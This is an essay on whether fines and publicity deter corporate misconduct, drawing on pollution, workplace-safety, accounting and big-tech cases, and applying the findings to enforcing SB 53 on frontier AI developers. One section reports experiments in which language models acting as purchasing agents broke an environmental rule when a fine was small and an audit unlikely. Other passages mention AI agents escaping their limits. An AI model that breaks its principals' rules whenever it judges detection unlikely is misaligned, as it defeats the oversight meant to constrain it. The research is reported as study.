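Factory studies do not show what managers consider when they decide whether to obey a rule. In a vignette experiment, managers read a short story, with details varied at random, about a fictional manager who breaks the law, and say how likely they would be to do the same. For *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) gave two such stories to 161 people, nearly all managers or executives. In one, a manager ignores an order from the US Environmental Protection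 Agency. In the other, a manager deliberately releases a toxic substance into a waterway at three times the permitted level.

Participants ruled out breaking the law in 82% of their answers about the toxic release, but in only 58% of those about the ignored order. This is a little worrying for AI regulation, because many duties under SB 53 are about documents and reports, and managers may see breaches as technicalities.

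Simpson and colleagues randomly varied the fictional company's finances, its ethics and compliance programme, and how it treated employees it caught offending. None of these details had a statistically significant effect on willingness to offend in the full analysis. Legal risk seemed to matter, but the researchers did not vary it. Instead, they asked each participant how likely an arrest or a lawsuit was and how much trouble it would cause, and combined the answers into a scale. A one-unit rise on that scale went with 43% lower odds of being willing to offend. A one-unit rise on the scale for informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates, went with 51% lower odds.

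These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. People who would never break the law may also be more likely to expect that lawbreakers get caught. The sample is also weak. Only two of the 48 companies the researchers approached supplied usable answers, and a separate mailing to environmental decision-makers had a response rate of about 12%.

Other research with managers gives less support to the idea that legal threats deter corporate crime. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?* describes an earlier vignette study of managers and business students, in which formal sanctions had no significant direct effect on the intention to offend, only an indirect one. For *Corporate-Crime Deterrence and Corporate-Control Policies*, Simpson (1992) interviewed 59 managers at three large manufacturers and found that they generally did not think in terms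 of deterrence when they faced ethical choices at work.

The 2013 survey modestly supports Coffee's view that the state should pursue individuals as well as companies. Managers' willingness to offend was more closely related to the sanctions they expected for themselves than to those they expected for the firm, although the two kinds of sanction were hard to separate statistically. Participants who thought the offence would help their careers were more willing to commit it, and the threat of informal consequences seemed to restrain them less. An executive whose shares would rise sharply after an early model release faces a similar but much larger temptation.

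### Simulations with language models

Researchers have begun to run deterrence experiments on language models, which they can test thousands of times for little money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental rule that favoured certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost an extra $2,400.

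Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the rule was phrased as a command with no mention of a fine. When the instructions added a $2,400 fine and an "unlikely" audit, its compliance fell to 34%. With a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, it returned to 100%. Some other models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed the command whether or not the instructions mentioned the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues see the same effect as in the day-care study, but the instructions that mentioned the small fine also said an audit was unlikely. The experiment therefore cannot show whether mentioning a fine would reduce compliance if detection were certain, as it was for the parents in Haifa.

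The simulation also tested a version of general deterrence by telling some models that a peer company had paid a fine. Under a weakly enforced rule, this raised compliance from 8% to 92% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. For GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The individual percentages are imprecise because each condition had only 25 runs, but the largest changes are far too big to be noise.

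*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) simulates AI regulation more closely, with language models playing a developer, a regulator and a user. The developer saves 0.5 points by ignoring safety rules but loses 1.5 if the regulator is strict. If users adopt its product regardless, it should comply whenever the chance of a strict regulator exceeds one in three. The models often departed from such calculations, and their behaviour differed. When users could see the regulator's reputation, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development, while agents running on Mistral Large showed little trust. The one-shot games kept the punishment at 1.5 points and varied the regulator's reward for catching violators, so they cannot show whether a larger fine would have deterred more.

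It is unclear whether models in such games understand what they are playing. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tested this in a simulated race between AI companies (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Models that could recite the rules well often lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the expected payoffs, and rewording the task without changing the rules could alter their later choices. A real company board also answers to shareholders, faces rivals and has its own money at stake, which a prompt cannot reproduce. A language model may also have read about the day-care study during training and be repeating its famous result. The simulations are useful for finding ways a penalty might backfire, and they bear directly on companies that let AI agents make purchases, but they are poor evidence of how executives would respond to a fine.

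### From many factories to a few developers

There are too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment on the companies themselves. Suppose a regulator could fine three of six developers by lottery, and exactly those three then improved their safety testing. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so even if the fines had no effect, the lottery would pick the three that improved one time in 20. Even a perfect result would therefore barely reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

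Randomizing audits within each company is more practical. A regulator with enough access could audit a random selection of research projects, then compare how often AI agents later escaped their limits in audited and unaudited projects. It would need to look equally hard for escapes in both groups. The comparison could show whether audits change how engineers work, but not whether a fine changes a board's decision to release a model.

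There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator can visit them all, so targeting means choosing which experiments to examine. The regulator cannot examine every experiment, and the developer knows far better which ones are risky. Workplace inspectors have a long list of familiar hazards to look for. Until AI inspectors have a similar list, they might achieve less per visit than the American studies suggest.

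The Haifa day-care result is more relevant to wealthy developers because SB 53's maximum fine is small compared with the sales they might lose by delaying a release. But lateness could rise in Haifa only because parents had been holding back from arriving late, and a developer that already does no more than the law requires isn't holding back. A small fine is more likely to weaken the restraint of a developer that postpones releases at its own expense, partly because it fears what a regulator might do, and then sees a rival settle for $1 million.

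## How much compliance one enforcement case produces in other industries

A rival's settlement could also make a developer more careful, because it shows the regulator is willing to act. Economists have measured how companies respond to such news in industries with many more enforcement cases than AI. Some of the best evidence comes from water pollution, workplace safety and company accounts.

The effect of these penalties is hard to measure because regulators don't impose them at random. They look for violations where they expect to find them. If a state fines the ten dirtiest of its hundred factories, those ten will probably still pollute more than the others a year later, even if the fines worked. Comparing the two groups could lead someone to conclude that fines cause pollution. Comparing a company's record before and after a fine can instead make the fine look more effective than it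 was, because regulators tend to fine a company after an unusually bad spell, and the next year would probably have been better anyway.

### Paper mills and the regulator's reputation

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American pulp, paper and paperboard mills under 23 regulatory authorities. Each mill had a permit that limited the organic waste and suspended solids in its wastewater, and it had to report its discharges every month, so violations appear in the records whether or not an inspector visited. Mills could lie, but employees who lied risked prison, and reported violations were not significantly more common in months when an inspector came. From 1988 to 1996 the mills committed 423 violations and the authorities imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

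In the year after one additional fine, the violation rate among mills across the state fell by about 67%. Most of this was a drop of about 64% shared by every mill in the state, including those that weren't fined. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the other mills, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier studies missed most of the benefit because they looked only at the fined company.

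To account for regulators targeting dirtier mills, Shimshack and Ward added each mill's average number of inspections, fines and formal orders over the whole period to their model. The estimates for these measures then depend on how a mill's behaviour changed over time, and much less on whether it was dirty to begin with. A regulator may also visit a mill because it suspects a problem that month. To correct for this, they used the rate at which the regulator inspected other mills in the same month, which reflects how active its inspectors were but should not depend on suspicions about one mill. Without these corrections, mills that had recently received a formal order seemed significantly more likely to violate their limits, but the difference was no longer significant once the corrections were made.

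Violations might have fallen even without the fine, and this is harder to rule out. But periods of high violations that the model could not explain faded within about three months, and fines came more than five months after the violation on average, so most of these periods had probably ended before the fine. A wider crackdown might still explain part of the fall. A state that has just decided to fine one mill may also be telephoning the others, and the data would not show this because they include only formal actions.

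The two-thirds fall also represents a small number of violations. The 23 authorities had about two violations each per year, so a fall of that size would prevent one or two a year in a typical jurisdiction, and more in the states with the worst records. The estimated effect dropped to about 27% in the second year, and that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on compliance, but there were only 44 of them, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Most required a mill to obey a limit it already had. A developer ordered to take an AI model off the market loses revenue from the first day, so this result is weak evidence about such orders. It gives more reason to doubt that warning letters improve compliance.

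Shimshack and Ward explain the large effect on other mills through the regulator's reputation. Mill managers do not know how strict their regulator is and learn from what it does to others. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is strict and fines half of all violations, and an 80% chance that it is lenient and fines one in twenty. The manager then expects a violation to lead to a fine with probability

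0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

If the regulator fines a neighbour for a violation, the chance that the regulator is strict rises to 0.10/0.14, or 71%, and the manager's risk of a fine rises to 37%. If the next violation in the state goes unpunished, the manager's risk drops to 31%. A single fine can therefore matter a lot where fines are rare, but its effect fades unless the regulator keeps fining violators.

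Parents at the Haifa day-care centres may have concluded from the fine that the owner was lenient. The mills probably concluded the opposite because they had started with different expectations. Their regulators imposed one fine for every 18 violations, so a fine was evidence that the regulator was tougher than they had expected.

Whether a fine was imposed seemed to matter much more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced the violation rate by a further 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut violations by only about 7%. This gives some support to the criminologists' view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. But the estimate rests on the assumption that each doubling has roughly the same effect, and few of the fines were large, so it is not a reliable guide to penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars.

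### Mills that were already within their limits

*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007) tested whether companies that already obey the rules respond when a neighbour is fined. It used data on 251 mills in 28 states and 39 fines, which averaged $32,700. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the organic waste and about 30% of the suspended solids they were permitted.

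After a fine on another mill in the same state, average discharges fell by about 6% for organic waste and 8% for solids. Shimshack and Ward compared each mill with its own record and allowed for its long-term trend, so permanently dirty mills could not distort the result. They also randomly reshuffled the fines among the mills at each date. If a national event such as a recession had caused the fall, the reshuffled fines should have appeared to work too, but their effect was negligible.

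Mills well below their limits also improved. The improvement appeared among both the cleanest quarter of mills and the dirtiest tenth, and the threshold for being in the dirtiest tenth was only about 75% of the limit for organic waste and 62% for solids. For solids, the response was more than two and a half times as large among the dirtiest mills as among the cleanest.

Mills had a practical reason to discharge less than their permits allowed. Their treatment plants rely on microorganisms that react to temperature and acidity, so discharges vary from month to month. About half the violations for organic waste came from mills that normally discharged less than half the permitted amount. When a fine seems more likely, managers lower their average discharge to reduce the chance of an accidental violation. Mills that were more likely to exceed the organic waste limit by accident did respond more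 strongly to a neighbour's fine. Much of the equipment also removes both pollutants at once, so controlling one reduced the other.

AI developers face a similar uncertainty, since they cannot predict exactly what a new model will do. A credible penalty for an escape by an AI agent could lead a developer to add more isolation and monitoring than it expects to need. But the mills had a numerical limit and could see every month how far below it they were, whereas developers have no comparable measure of the risk that an agent escapes.

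### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

A fine can influence only the companies that hear of it. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of its ten regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, then head of the agency, called this "regulation by shaming".

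In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used a regression discontinuity design at the press-release threshold to separate the effect of publicity from the tendency of bad workplaces to attract it. A factory with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. If other factories near the first improve more than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason.

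The method fails if somebody can push a penalty to one side of the threshold. Johnson (2017), a draft of the article, reports checks on the method. OSHA did not announce the threshold publicly, so employers had little chance to bargain their way below it, and penalties did not bunch on either side. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the threshold were alike in the characteristics Johnson could measure. Johnson found no effect at false thresholds set at other amounts. Before 2009, a $40,000 penalty improved compliance nearby in the two regions that already publicised penalties of that size, and had no effect elsewhere.

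Offices did not follow the rule strictly, so Johnson had to scale up the results. Inspections within 5 km of a workplace just above the threshold, in the same sector, found 0.40 fewer violations than inspections near one just below. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the release caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about 0.40/0.24, or 1.7 per inspection. Johnson's online appendix repeats the calculation for wider circles:

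| Same-sector workplaces within | Fewer violations per inspection | Average without a release | Fall | Approximate 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | 37% | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | 37% | 0.3 to 1.4 |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% | 0.2 to 1.2 |

The often-quoted 73% fall in violations is therefore very uncertain, with a 95% range from slightly less than 20% to 100%. The evidence that publicity had some effect is stronger, because the effect appeared at every distance and lasted for the three years Johnson followed. Workplaces in other sectors did not respond, however close they were.

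Unlike the mills, these workplaces did not report their own violations every month, so Johnson could count violations only where an inspector went. This could bias the comparison. For example, if publicity prevents accidents at the worst sites, it also prevents the inspections that follow accidents, which changes the mix of sites in the data. In the 2017 draft, Johnson therefore repeated the analysis using only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, and the result hardly changed.

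Serious accidents seemed to fall too. Over three years, workplaces near one just above the threshold had 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. This figure is too large to take literally, because crossing the threshold raised the chance of a release by only about a quarter. Each release would have had to prevent more accidents than normally happened. The direction is encouraging, but serious accidents are so rare that chance could have inflated the estimate.

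The companies on both sides of the threshold paid nearly the same penalty, so the study measures the added effect of publicizing a fine, not the effect of the fine itself. Its findings apply to penalties of around $40,000, and only about 1% of inspections led to larger ones.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted that press releases could have such a broad effect. He told Safety+Health, in *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, that too many other variables affect safety. This objection is mostly weak because of the $40,000 threshold, since those variables would also have to change abruptly at that amount. His complaint that the policy ignored companies with many small violations is fairer, since an employer could have a hundred of them and still escape publicity.

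### How one release came to equal 210 inspections

Johnson concludes that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release. The calculation has the form

equivalent inspections = *N* × (fall per release / fall per inspection)

where *N* is the number of inspections that OSHA carries out at similar workplaces nearby. Johnson told Safety+Health that *N* is about 311 within 50 km over three years. Violations at those workplaces fell by about 30% after a typical release. A study from 2010 had found 48% fewer violations when inspectors returned to a workplace they had already visited. With these rounded numbers the answer is about 194, close to the published 210.

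The result depends heavily on how many neighbouring workplaces the calculation includes. The 2017 draft counted only those within 5 km, where there were about 20 inspections for each release, and put the figure at "at least 40". The estimated effect of a release at close range was about the same in both versions, so most of the increase from 40 to 210 came from counting workplaces over a larger area.

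OSHA also cannot replace inspections with press releases, because it has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds serious violations. The figure is better read as the extra compliance gained by publicising a severe case the agency has already completed. That gain is still large for an agency that inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year.

### Fear of the regulator or fear of the workers

Shimshack and Ward, who studied paper mills, think other companies respond to a fine because their managers come to expect more fines. Johnson instead thinks employers mainly fear what their own workers will do if the company's violations make the news. A press release reduced violations within 10 km by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were strong, but the estimated effect was almost exactly zero where they were weak.

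Other results in the online appendix fit Johnson's explanation. Companies with penalties just above the threshold later had 1.4 fewer violations per inspection than companies just below it, although both groups already knew how OSHA treated offenders. But the sample was small, and the effect was not significant when Johnson left out inspections that followed complaints and accidents. Nearby employers also reduced the violations missing from the release as much as the ones it mentioned, so they were not simply guessing what OSHA would look for next.

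Each explanation may be right for its own industry. The regulator often ignored the violations that mills reported, so the mills learned something valuable about it from news of a fine. A construction company that OSHA would probably never visit had more to fear from its own staff than from an inspection.

In 2015 OSHA proposed fines of $273,000 against the chemical company DuPont after four workers died at its plant in La Porte, Texas. Michaels criticised the company's safety systems in the press release, and he told Safety+Health that its chief executive came to see him as a result. The proposed fines were trivial for DuPont, as $1 million is for a frontier developer. The meeting is weak evidence that DuPont's plants became safer, but it suggests that a small penalty can still get top management's attention when an official publicly explains what the company did wrong.

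### Accounting cases and industry peers

Accounting manipulation is harder to observe than pollution from mills. Jennings, Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *The Deterrence Effects of SEC Enforcement and Class Action Litigation*, looked for changes in accruals, the parts of reported profit based on accounting entries instead of cash received. An example is a company's estimate of how many customers will pay their bills. Researchers treat accruals that normal business does not explain as a sign that managers may be inflating the results.

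After the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or private investors took action against a company, other companies in its industry reduced these unexplained accruals by 14% to 22% of their average return on assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets and a typical profit of $50 million, that would be a reduction of $7 million to $11 million. The sample covered 474 SEC actions and 1,111 class actions, according to *Study Finds Class Actions Deter Financial Wrongdoing*, a summary by the law firm Stoll Berne.

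The study partly avoids the targeting problem by measuring companies that the SEC had not accused, though Johnson's threshold avoids it better. The SEC may act when aggressive accounting in an industry is at its peak, and inflated accruals tend to reverse later because the expected cash never arrives. Some of the fall might therefore have happened without any enforcement case.

Kedia and Rajgopal's *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* found that companies near an SEC office, or in areas with more past enforcement, were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. The SEC was also more likely to investigate companies close to its offices. If closer scrutiny merely exposed more errors, nearby companies should have corrected their accounts more often, so the result suggests deterrence. However, companies near an SEC office may differ in other ways.

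Jennings and colleagues also found that an isolated case in an industry had no effect on other companies. They think that changing peers' behaviour takes repeated enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with the paper mills, where one more fine had a large effect. One possible reason is that every mill has a similar pollution limit and knows whether it exceeds it, so a fine is easy to interpret. An accounting case depends on particular transactions and judgments, so other managers can tell themselves that their own accounts are different. If an AI developer were penalised for breaking a safety framework it wrote for itself, its rivals could make a similar excuse.

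More enforcement can also discourage conduct that nobody meant to punish. *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* compares companies that came under closer SEC supervision after a 2007 reorganisation with companies that did not. The more closely supervised companies took fewer business risks, spent less on research and development, and innovated less. The effect was concentrated in companies whose managers had more reason to worry about their careers. An AI developer might likewise respond to a penalty by dropping useful research along with dangerous experiments.

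### Punishment alone and combined measures

Individual studies may give too favourable a picture, since researchers and journals prefer striking results. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that statistically averages 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It sorts measures against corporate crime into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

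Schell-Busey and colleagues found that punitive sanctions alone had no statistically significant effect on companies. Regulatory policies had a significant effect, but not consistently across types of study. Only combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some education or cooperation, and expect a combination of measures to work best.

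*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the longer review behind this paper, describes the effect of combined measures as small and rates the quality of the evidence as low. Older studies were more likely to find effects, perhaps because their designs were weaker. The criminologist John Braithwaite praised the meta-analysis but noted limits in the studies available for most of its tests (*In Search of Donald Campbell*, 2016). The search for studies ended in summer 2012, so the average leaves out Johnson's work. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan to add research published up to 2018.

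Differences in how studies measure deterrence may partly explain why the result for punishment is weak when violations at the paper mills fell by two-thirds. If a fine reduces violations by 64% at the fined mill and at all its neighbours, a researcher who uses the neighbours as a comparison group will find no effect. Studies that look only at repeat offending by the punished company would also miss most of the benefit, because it occurs at other companies.

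The mills were also subject to a combination of measures: monthly reporting, inspections about once a year, and possible prison terms for employees who filed false reports. Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of adding one more fine to this system. A fine is unlikely to have the same effect in an industry where the regulator rarely learns of violations. On this reading, the meta-analysis and the mill study both suggest that fines work best when a regulator can already see what companies are doing.

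### How far the estimates apply to AI developers

The figure of 210 inspections would be much smaller in an industry with few companies. If a frontier developer has five rivals and a regulator inspects each of them once, *N* is 5 instead of 311. Publicising a case would then be worth about three inspections, assuming a 30% fall per release and 48% per inspection. Using the 73% estimate for the closest neighbours raises that to about eight.

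Deterring even a few companies could have a large benefit, because each of five rivals accounts for far more of the total risk than one construction site does. If a penalty made all five 30% less likely to break a rule, it would reduce violations across nearly the whole frontier. The percentages are therefore more useful than the inspection count, if they carry over at all.

Publicizing a penalty may not have the same effect on frontier AI developers, because they have less to learn from publicity. OSHA's press releases reached managers who might otherwise never have heard of a nearby case, but a frontier developer's lawyers would probably know about an investigation of a rival long before it ended. They could still learn from the final penalty how severe the regulator is. If a developer's estimate of the chance of a penalty from California's attorney general rose from 14% to 37%, as the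 mill manager's did, the expected penalty for a violation would rise from $140,000 to $370,000, assuming SB 53's maximum of $1 million. That increase could justify hiring someone to file reports on time, but not postponing a major model.

The mills also had much less to gain from a violation than frontier AI developers do. A $48,000 fine might well exceed a mill's profit from breaching a pollution limit for a month. Legal caps keep most penalties on frontier developers below the profit from a violation that speeds up a release.

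Employees of AI companies might supply some of the pressure that unions did in Johnson's study. Skilled researchers can complain publicly or threaten to leave for a rival. Johnson said in the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) that workers at companies such as Google already used social media to expose bad practices, but he treated the effect of this as a question for future research. Staff whose wealth depends on their employer's shares may prefer to keep quiet, however.

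The mills' response weakened in the second year, and an isolated accounting case had no effect, but repeated enforcement is difficult with so few AI developers. If California brought one case a year among six developers, each would face a case only once every six years on average. But every developer would see a new penalty in the industry each year, and the mill study suggests that this matters more than which developer is penalized. The state would have to keep detecting violations it could prove.

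The mill estimates probably transfer best to duties that resemble a discharge limit, such as publishing a risk assessment before releasing a model. Every developer has that duty, and anyone can check whether a developer has met it. One penalty for a missing assessment could plausibly make the other developers publish theirs. The estimates fit the duty to contain experimental agents much less well. Developers run different experiments, outsiders cannot count the failures, and a developer may reasonably doubt that a rival's penalty for an accident helps predict whether it would be penalized for its own.

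## Large technology companies after record fines

Frontier developers have more in common with Facebook and Google than with a paper mill. These companies are very rich and can change a product for a billion users with a software update. Google and Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) also train frontier models. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was about a hundred thousand times the average fine on a mill. Like most penalties on these companies, it came with a conduct order, so it is hard to tell whether the fine or the order changed anything. There is no comparison group, and most of the evidence comes from the sequence of events.

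### Facebook's first privacy order

The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of misleading its users about privacy. The settlement, which became final in August 2012, carried no fine. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how it handled personal information and required a reasonable privacy programme.

The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook broke this order within months. When someone installed an app on Facebook, the app could collect data about that person's friends, including friends who had chosen stricter settings. Facebook's main privacy page mentioned this in May 2012, but the company removed the notice four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop the sharing, but told developers of existing apps that they had another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

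By then the public knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook could have faced a financial penalty for each breach of the order, yet more than six years passed between the first alleged breach and a penalty. In Becker's terms, the probability of paying was too low for the threat of a penalty to deter Facebook much. The FTC seems to have reached the same conclusion, since its next order relied far less on Facebook's own account of its behaviour.

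### The $5 billion penalty and the second order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost twenty times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The sum was 9% of its 2018 revenue, or 33 days of sales. Facebook also accepted a new order lasting twenty years, which required it to:

- review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch, and record its decisions
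- create an independent privacy committee on its board, which alone could remove the company's privacy compliance officers
- submit to an outside assessor who had to do independent testing and could not rely mainly on what managers said
- report any incident that exposed the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and a false certificate would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Some experts had expected the FTC to fine him personally or limit his authority, according to MPR News (2019). Certification is a milder way to address Coffee's objection that managers do not bear the company's fine. It does not penalise an honest executive, but it gives him a reason to ask his staff difficult questions before he signs.

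Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement with Facebook. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it did not change the advertising business that had rewarded the company for collecting the data.

Facebook's shares rose by nearly 2% on 12 July 2019, when newspapers reported that the FTC had approved a $5 billion settlement with the company. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The penalty still cost Facebook money, but the settlement was no worse than investors had feared, and perhaps they were relieved to see the uncertainty end.

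### What Facebook spent on privacy

The number of people working mainly on privacy in Facebook's product, engineering and operations teams grew from a few hundred at the end of 2019 to more than 3,000 at the end of 2023, according to Meta's *Privacy progress update*. Meta (2025) put its spending on its privacy programme since 2019 at more than $8 billion as of January 2025. On these figures, the programme cost 60% more than the fine.

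The order explains this spending better than the fine does. Once Facebook had agreed to pay the $5 billion, hiring another thousand privacy staff could not reduce the bill. But the order required the company to review every new product and submit to an outside assessor, so it needed reviewers and records. Facebook's own privacy chief credited the settlement as a whole, writing in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach (Protti, 2021).

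The fine probably still mattered indirectly. Facebook had treated the 2012 order lightly and had just learned what violating an order could cost, so it had more reason to take the second seriously. This effect can't be separated from that of the stricter terms, because the FTC introduced both on the same day.

Meta would have spent some of the $8 billion without the FTC, because the GDPR had applied since May 2018, California's privacy law took effect in 2020, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal had embarrassed the company worldwide. Meta also chose what to count, and it has an interest in reporting a large number. Even at face value, the sum is only a little over 1% of Meta's revenue in those years. Still, few companies have reported a compliance effort this large after a single case, and the effort concerned the same kind of conduct that the FTC had punished.

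### The alleged breaches of the second order

In May 2023 the FTC (2023) accused Meta of violating the new order too, and called this its third privacy action against the company. The dates weaken the accusation as evidence that the $5 billion fine had failed.

One allegation is that Messenger Kids, an app that let parents approve their children's contacts, allowed children to talk to people no parent had approved in some group chats and video calls. This lasted from late 2017 to mid-2019. Because it was over by about the time the FTC announced the penalty, it can't show whether the penalty deterred later violations.

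The FTC also alleged that Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user had not opened it for 90 days, but let some developers keep that access until mid-2020. This conduct did outlast the penalty, by about a year. For deterrence, the most serious allegation is that the outside assessor found gaps in the privacy programme even after Facebook had paid the penalty, hired staff and reorganised. The FTC said these gaps were broad and significant enough to pose substantial risks to the public.

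The increase in reported problems may partly reflect better detection, since the assessor's job was to find gaps. The 2012 order had produced no comparable list, even though Facebook was allegedly breaking it for years. Meta (2024) replied that the incidents were technical errors it had disclosed itself. If so, a harsher order may discourage Meta from reporting its own faults.

The FTC proposed barring Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from releasing any new or modified product until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. A similar rule for a frontier developer would let an outside assessor delay a model release.

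Meta went to court to stop the FTC from reopening the settlement. A judge dismissed the challenge, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025). In November 2026 the company's lawyer was still arguing that a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, as Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports. By then the dispute over who could change the settlement had lasted three and a half years, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

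The Cambridge Analytica scandal later led to a much larger penalty. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's unfair practices law 43 million times, with each violation carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The state was first awarded about $220 billion, but a judge cut this to $25 billion, with 15% annual interest until Meta pays (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The reduced award is about $580 per violation before interest.

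California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the same number of violations there could bring a penalty of more than $100 billion. But the New Mexico penalty came more than eight years after the scandal became public, and few of the managers who made the original decisions were probably considering it at the time.

### Google's competition fines in the EU

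Google has faced a longer series of record fines than Facebook. The European Commission has repeatedly found that Google used its dominance in one market to protect or promote its other businesses.

| Decision | Conduct the Commission found | Fine | What the EU's General Court did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Shopping | Placing its own price-comparison service above rivals in search results | €2.42 billion | Upheld the fine in 2021 |
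| 2018, Android | Making phone makers install Google Search and Chrome to get its app store, among other restrictions | €4.34 billion | Upheld most of the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion |
| 2019, AdSense | Contract terms that kept rivals' search adverts off other websites | €1.49 billion | Annulled the decision in 2024 |
| 2025, advertising technology | Favouring its own advertising exchange | €2.95 billion | – |

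Google changed its products after the Commission's Shopping and Android decisions. In the Shopping case, the Commission gave it 90 days to treat rival comparison services equally or pay up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover for each further day. Google then let rivals bid against its own service for places in the shopping box at the top of its results. After the Android decision, it began licensing its app store in Europe separately from Search and Chrome, charged phone makers for the store, and later showed users of new phones a choice of search engines.

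Google's changes did little more than the orders required. Rival comparison services complained that they now had to pay Google for traffic they had once received for free. The Android order changed phone makers' contracts much more than it changed the market, and Google kept more than 90% of mobile searches in Europe. This doesn't prove the remedy failed, because many people may prefer Google.

In the AdSense case, Google dropped the disputed terms in 2016, soon after the Commission sent it formal charges. The fine came three years later, so it could not have caused the change. A credible accusation can sometimes change a company's behavior before any fine, at least when the company loses little by giving up the practice.

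The advertising case is the best evidence on whether the earlier fines had a wider effect. The Commission found in 2025 that Google had favoured its own exchange since at least 2014, so the conduct began before the first fine and continued through all three. The 2017 fine was for giving Google's own service an advantage over competitors, but it evidently did not persuade the company to stop similar conduct in a more profitable market. The Commission fined Google again in July 2026.

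Google has a partial defence. Lawyers disagreed about when it was illegal for a dominant company to favour its own services, and the EU's highest court settled the Shopping case only in September 2024. A company that thinks it will win on appeal has less reason to apply a decision to its other products. Frontier developers will be in the same position for some years, because no court has yet interpreted most of the rules written for them. Nobody can observe what Google would have done without the Commission's fines, either, and they may have led it to abandon other plans that would have brought further cases.

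The General Court cut the total of the first three fines by about a fifth. This lowers the expected penalty somewhat, but much less than a low chance of detection would. The delay probably matters more, because Google could earn money from a disputed practice for most of a decade before the final judgment.

### Share prices and GDPR fines

Researchers have studied many more cases under the GDPR, usually by measuring the effect on the company's share price with an event study. They use the movement of the wider market to predict how the shares would have moved around the day of an announcement without the news. The difference between the actual and predicted movement, called the abnormal return, is their estimate of the news's effect.

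*The impact of GDPR infringement fines on the market value of firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2023) found an average abnormal return of about −1% in the three days after a fine. In almost every case, the company lost far more in market value than it had to pay. At that rate, a company worth €50 billion that receives a €5 million fine would lose €500 million, a hundred times the fine. Investors may expect lawsuits or lost customers to follow. A large company's shares often move by 1% in a day for no clear reason, so the average is more reliable than the loss calculated for any one company.

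A fall in the share price is a cost to shareholders and need not accompany a change in conduct. Managers might ignore a 1% fall that reverses within a month. Facebook's shares rose on the news of its $5 billion penalty, yet the company then hired thousands of privacy staff. A fall can even result from better conduct, if investors expect the company to give up a profitable practice. Event studies therefore help to show whether a fine is costly to the company, which is only the first step in Becker's argument.

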